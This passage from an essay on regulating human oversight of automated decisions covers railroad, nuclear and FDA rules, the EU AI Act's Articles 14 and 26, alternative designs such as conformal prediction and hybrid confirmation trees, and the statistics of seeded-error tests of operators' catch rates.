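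The railroad rules also require a risk assessment that covers interactions between subsystems and states an upper bound on the risk with a "high degree of confidence". In the parallel rules for locomotive electronics, the Code of Federal Regulations defines that phrase as the existence of a credible safety analysis, not as a statistical confidence level. The regulator can also order a third-party assessment, for which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets minimum requirements.

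Railroad rules require companies to document their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience in service. This requirement would have been especially useful in the certification of the 737 MAX, because a written assumption that pilots respond within four seconds would have been easy to compare with the first Lion Air crew's response.

The nuclear rules followed the Three Mile Island accident. They are short, but as of 2022 they relied on 563 pages of guidelines on displays, alarms, workstations and automation, which also refer to operator training and methods of validating the design. Separate rules set the minimum number of licensed operators on shift. The regulator therefore controls both who the operators are and what they see, while few of the laws on automated decisions cover both.

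The FDA requires tests with users for some medical devices, including machines that compress the chest of a patient in cardiac arrest. Its guidance tells companies to consider where people will use the device, which may be a dark or noisy room, a room with several similar models, or a shaking ambulance. Boeing's simulator test would have been poor by this standard because it left out the alarms. These requirements do not apply to the decision support software that Congress exempted from device regulation.

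A usability test mainly shows whether people can operate a device, and they may operate it perfectly but still overlook a wrong reading. Small tests are also imprecise. If 15 nurses all use a device correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. None of the three sets of rules requires users to catch a minimum share of the machine's errors.

The approach could still spread to other machines. HFES (2022), the American professional society for human factors specialists, asked the road-safety regulator to require human factors assessments for automated vehicles, with defined performance criteria and third-party review. It cited the FDA's device guidance as a model.

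### Deciding what the person is for

Regulators can measure an operator's performance only if they know what the operator is supposed to achieve. Crootof and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to state the person's role before they write any other requirement. They list nine roles:

- **Corrective:** fix errors, adapt general advice to an unusual case, or counter bias.
- **Resilience:** take over or shut the system down when the machine fails.
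- **Justificatory:** give reasons for a decision.
- **Dignitary:** protect the dignity of the people affected.
- **Accountability:** bear responsibility or blame.
- **Stand-in:** represent other people or human values, or serve as proof that something has been done.
- **Friction:** slow the process down.
- **Warm body:** keep a job in human hands.
- **Interface:** help people use the system.

A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who explains a decision needs to understand it but doesn't need power over it, and a person who is there only to take the blame needs neither. The share of errors caught is the right measure for a person whose role is to correct them. It is largely irrelevant when the person is there to protect someone's dignity, as when a court keeps a judge in sentencing for the defendant's sake, which it might do even if a program predicted reoffending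 better.

Companies and professions may disguise one role for the human operator as another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs can easily claim that its members are needed to correct errors, and a manufacturer is unlikely to admit that it wants somebody to blame. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that state the role clearly and penalties for those that refuse or misstate it. If a company says its operators are there to correct errors, a regulator can ask for evidence that they do.

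### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the human overseer a mainly corrective role. Article 14 covers the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and Article 26 covers the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) and (2) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. | how to measure "effectively" |
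| 14(3) | The provider builds in oversight measures or specifies measures for the deployer, in proportion to the risk. | whether the measures work with real users |
| 14(4)(a) and (c) | The overseer can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. | how often the overseer does so correctly |
| 14(4)(b) | The overseer can remain aware of automation bias. | whether awareness reduces the bias |
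| 14(4)(d) and (e) | The overseer can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. | whether the overseer does so at the right time |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. | how many false matches the pair rejects |
| 26(1) and (2) | The deployer follows the instructions and assigns oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. | how many cases each person may handle |
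| 26(5) and (6) | The deployer monitors the system, reports serious problems and keeps automatic logs. | whether overseers' mistakes count as a problem to monitor |

The act is unusual in mentioning automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to recognize the bias, and awareness has done little to reduce it in experiments. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled the physicians even though they had been trained on AI.

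Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for requiring deployers only to follow the provider's manual, which left nobody with a duty to train overseers or give them authority. Article 26 of the final act imposes that duty. But formal authority may be of little use to an operator who is punished for using it. American doctors, for instance, are allowed to overrule a NarxCare score for opioid misuse, but risk prosecution for overprescribing if they do.

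The act still divides responsibility for the combination of person and machine between the provider and the deployer. The provider can measure the system's error rate but may not know who will oversee it, while the deployer knows its staff but often lacks technical information about the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, found this problem when they worked with a bank on a hypothetical recruitment system. A provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to get the information it needs, and then cannot pass it on to the recruiters who make the final decision.

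The clearest omission in the EU AI Act is a requirement to test the human overseer and the system together. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A provider could include the share of system errors that overseers catch, but the act neither specifies this metric nor sets a minimum for it. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

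These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices to 2 August 2028. Guidance is also incomplete. Draft guidelines from the European Commission, open for comment until June 2026, cover how to classify systems as high-risk. Punzi and colleagues found that the act gives providers little operational guidance, and turned Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for them. It is unclear whether the European standards bodies have finished a standard on human oversight.

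Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that regulators can enforce Article 14. They can see that a company has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could rescue a failing system, an ability that fades when the system works well. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes relying on contracts in which a provider promises to pay if its human fallback fails. Such a promise would be expensive for a provider with poor overseers, so making one would signal that a provider's overseers are good.

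Under this solution, if a client can prove only half of all failures, the payment for each proven failure must be twice the loss to compensate the client on average, but courts may refuse to enforce a payment larger than the loss. The contract protects the client, who may not be the person wrongly refused a job or a loan. Bauer is right that attendance and training records are poor evidence of ability, but a regulator can measure ability directly by giving overseers cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

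### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes a broader reform for governments, which he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence, and then get approval from the public or an elected body.

In the written justification, the agency would first consider whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests.

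| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | people decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | people decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | the algorithm decides all or most cases | people decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. This happened in Douer and Meyer's experiments when weak operators used a strong system.

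If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must show that they can do so. Developers would begin with cheap online experiments on lay people to find obvious problems and try out remedies. They would then run tests with the people who will do the job, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that it would improve decisions. Afterwards the agency would keep recording overrides and check them for racial disparities, because officials can change how they use an algorithm over time.

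For the approval stage, Green points to an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. A vote makes the agency's leaders answerable for choosing the system, so they cannot blame its failures entirely on the staff, though the vote does not make operators more accurate.

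The main objections are cost and delay. Crootof and colleagues favour regulating the whole system, but accept that detailed and expensive rules will not always be worthwhile, especially where mistakes do not threaten lives. Delay can do harm because officials working without the algorithm make errors too. If Sweden had adopted AI-supported mammography earlier, screening might have found some cancers sooner.

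An invented example shows when testing is worth the delay. Suppose an agency will use an algorithm for five years. If officials work well with it, it prevents 200 errors a year; if they do not, it adds 200. A test that takes six months will show which is true. If the agency is 80% sure that the algorithm will help, adopting it immediately prevents an expected

5 × (0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 200) = 600 errors,

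while testing first, and adopting it only if it helps, prevents

4.5 × 0.8 × 200 = 720.

In this example, the agency should skip the test only if it is more than about 91% sure. The case for testing is weaker if the agency would quickly notice and abandon a harmful algorithm, but without measurements it might never notice. An agency can avoid most of the delay by introducing the algorithm for a random half of cases, as Dane County did.

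Measured performance is only part of Green's test, because he acknowledges that even perfect reviewers would not justify every use. By correcting all of a surveillance program's false matches, for example, they might make it harder to argue against the surveillance itself.

### Judging first and giving reasons

If operators perform badly in a test, a designer can try to change how they work, for example by making them commit to a judgment before they see the machine's output. This improved decisions in several experiments that Green cites.

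But people who have committed to a view tend to keep it, even when it is wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, people whose first judgment conflicted with the advice rejected most wrong advice but also most correct advice. Judging first therefore suits tasks where the operator is about as good as the machine, and could do harm where the machine is much better. It also saves no time, because the operator still does the whole task, and it is impossible when the operator learns of an emergency from an alarm.

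Designers can also force operators to reflect by asking for written reasons. Some agencies require reasons and a supervisor's approval when an official overrides an algorithm, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. It could easily backfire by making it easier to accept the output than to override it, as happened in the data-labelling experiment, where correcting took extra effort. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official accepted the output. That would remove the incentive to accept, but it is untested.

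Explanations from the machine are an even less reliable aid. In Berger and colleagues' data, expert dermatologists who received an AI's diagnosis were no more accurate with an explanation than without one.

### Sending only some cases to people

Operators would have more time for each case if they handled fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers instead of one. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the correct answer, say at least 95% of the time. If the set contains a single answer, the machine uses it without human input. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

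The operator cannot fix the errors that the guarantee allows. In 1,000 cases, up to 50 sets may lack the correct answer. If such a set contains one answer, nobody reviews the case, and if it contains several, the person can choose only among wrong ones, so the design prevents anyone from catching these errors. A designer can require 99% instead, which cuts the number to 10, but the machine will then produce larger sets and send more cases to people. The guarantee also applies on average to cases like those used to set up the method, so it may fail when conditions change. If the decisions are about people, those the machine makes alone can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

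Operators may prefer to check a selection of an AI's outputs rather than all of them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tends to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were about how people experienced the work and what they wanted from an interface, and did not measure how many errors they caught. Checking only borderline cases can also miss errors that a machine makes with high confidence.

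### Combining independent judgments

Berger and colleagues propose a larger change, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's advice.

Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to calculate how pairs of people would have performed if they had worked this way. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The weakest third of decision-makers gained the most, 8 points, while the strongest third gained about 2. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

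The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than people with advice, because people often made the same mistakes as the AI. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the second person rejected that answer only 47% of the time.

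This can be expressed with the catch rate *d* and the wrong-override rate *f*. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each person is right with probability *p*, and that everyone's errors are independent. The tree corrects an AI error only if both people are right, and spoils a correct answer only if both are wrong, so

*d* = *p*² and *f* = (1 − *p*)².

If people are right 70% of the time, *d* is only 49%, but *f* is 9%. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the average in these datasets, the tree would be right in about 81% of cases. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the tree would be right in only 87%, so the AI would do better alone. For people of this ability, the tree stops improving on the AI once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so actual results would be worse than the formula predicts.

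A regulator who wants the fewest errors overall might therefore choose the tree, while one who mainly fears the machine's errors might prefer to keep the machine as an adviser. The choice also depends on how accurate the staff are. The tree performed worse than advice in three of 16 comparisons that involved explained advice, and all three came from a task in which people alone were right only 51% of the time. An organisation can reduce this risk by using its most experienced people as the second judge.

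Berger and colleagues built the tree from decisions people had made for other purposes, and no organisation in their data used it. A real second judge would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, which might change their decision.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The tester adds known errors to ordinary cases and counts how many the operators correct. Anthropic used this method when it planted dangerous commands among those its testers had to approve. Airport security services similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags.

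Suppose a regulator wants evidence that operators catch more than 80% of a machine's errors, and accepts a 5% risk of passing a system whose operators catch only 80%. Such operators would catch all of *n* errors with probability 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 14, where it is 4.4%. The smallest possible test therefore has 14 seeded errors, and the operators must catch them all.

A test that small would also fail most good operators, because an operator with a true catch rate of 90% would catch all 14 only 23% of the time. Larger tests can allow some misses.

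| Seeded errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 85% | Chance of passing if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 10% | 23% |
| 50 | 45 | 22% | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 35% | 88% |
| 200 | 170 | about 55% | about 99% |

With 100 errors, a system whose operators catch 90% will usually pass. But these figures treat every error as an independent trial, and one careless operator may miss many. Suppose that 36 operators each review 100 cases with five seeded errors, and that the correlation between one operator's results is 0.2. The 180 errors then provide only as much information as

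180 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 100

independent ones. At two minutes a case, the test takes 120 hours of work, a modest cost for a system that will make decisions about thousands of people.

The same test should measure wrong overrides, or operators could pass by rejecting everything. If the machine errs in 5% of cases and operators catch 80% of those errors, they reduce the total only if they spoil fewer than

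0.05 × 0.8 / 0.95 = 4.2%

of the correct outputs. A regulator could also set a limit on the errors that remain after review and let companies choose how to meet it. A hybrid confirmation tree could meet such a limit even though it would fail a requirement to catch 80%.

The test conditions have to resemble real work. Operators should have their normal workload, and the seeded errors should be about as common and as hard to spot as the machine's own. If operators see an error in every second case, they will watch more closely than they would in normal work. The test should also last long enough for attention to fade, since the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell sharply over a session. Errors that nobody has thought of cannot be seeded, so the test estimates the catch rate only for known kinds of error.

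Some assumptions about operators are too demanding to verify by testing. To show a catch rate above 99.99%, the level that the 737 MAX calculation required of pilots, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 seeded failures with no misses. Rare, extreme events are also hard to simulate. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and, against his orders, did not respond. He was right, but nobody can calculate from one decision how often officers in his position would be right. Designers therefore have to find another safeguard when safety depends on near-perfect operators.

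When a system fails the test, one option is for the regulator to let the company redesign the interface or the work, for instance by giving operators more time or access to the original records, and then repeat the test with new errors and new operators. The regulator should limit the number of attempts, because a system with a true catch rate of 80% would have about a one-in-five chance of passing at least once in five tries.

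If operators fail only under some conditions, the regulator can restrict the system's use. Experienced radiologists might pass where novices fail, or operators might pass with 50 cases a day but not with 200. The approval would then cover only the experience level and workload at which operators passed, much as the FDA's exemption for decision support excludes urgent decisions.

The remaining option is to require a better machine. Suppose that a company expected 50 errors per 1,000 cases and an 80% catch rate, which would leave 10 uncorrected errors. If operators turn out to catch 40%, the machine may make no more than

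10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16 errors per 1,000

to leave the same number. If the company cannot show that operators catch any, the limit is 10. Operators will probably check a better machine less carefully, so the company would have to measure the catch rate again after improving it, and continue to seed errors once the system is in use.
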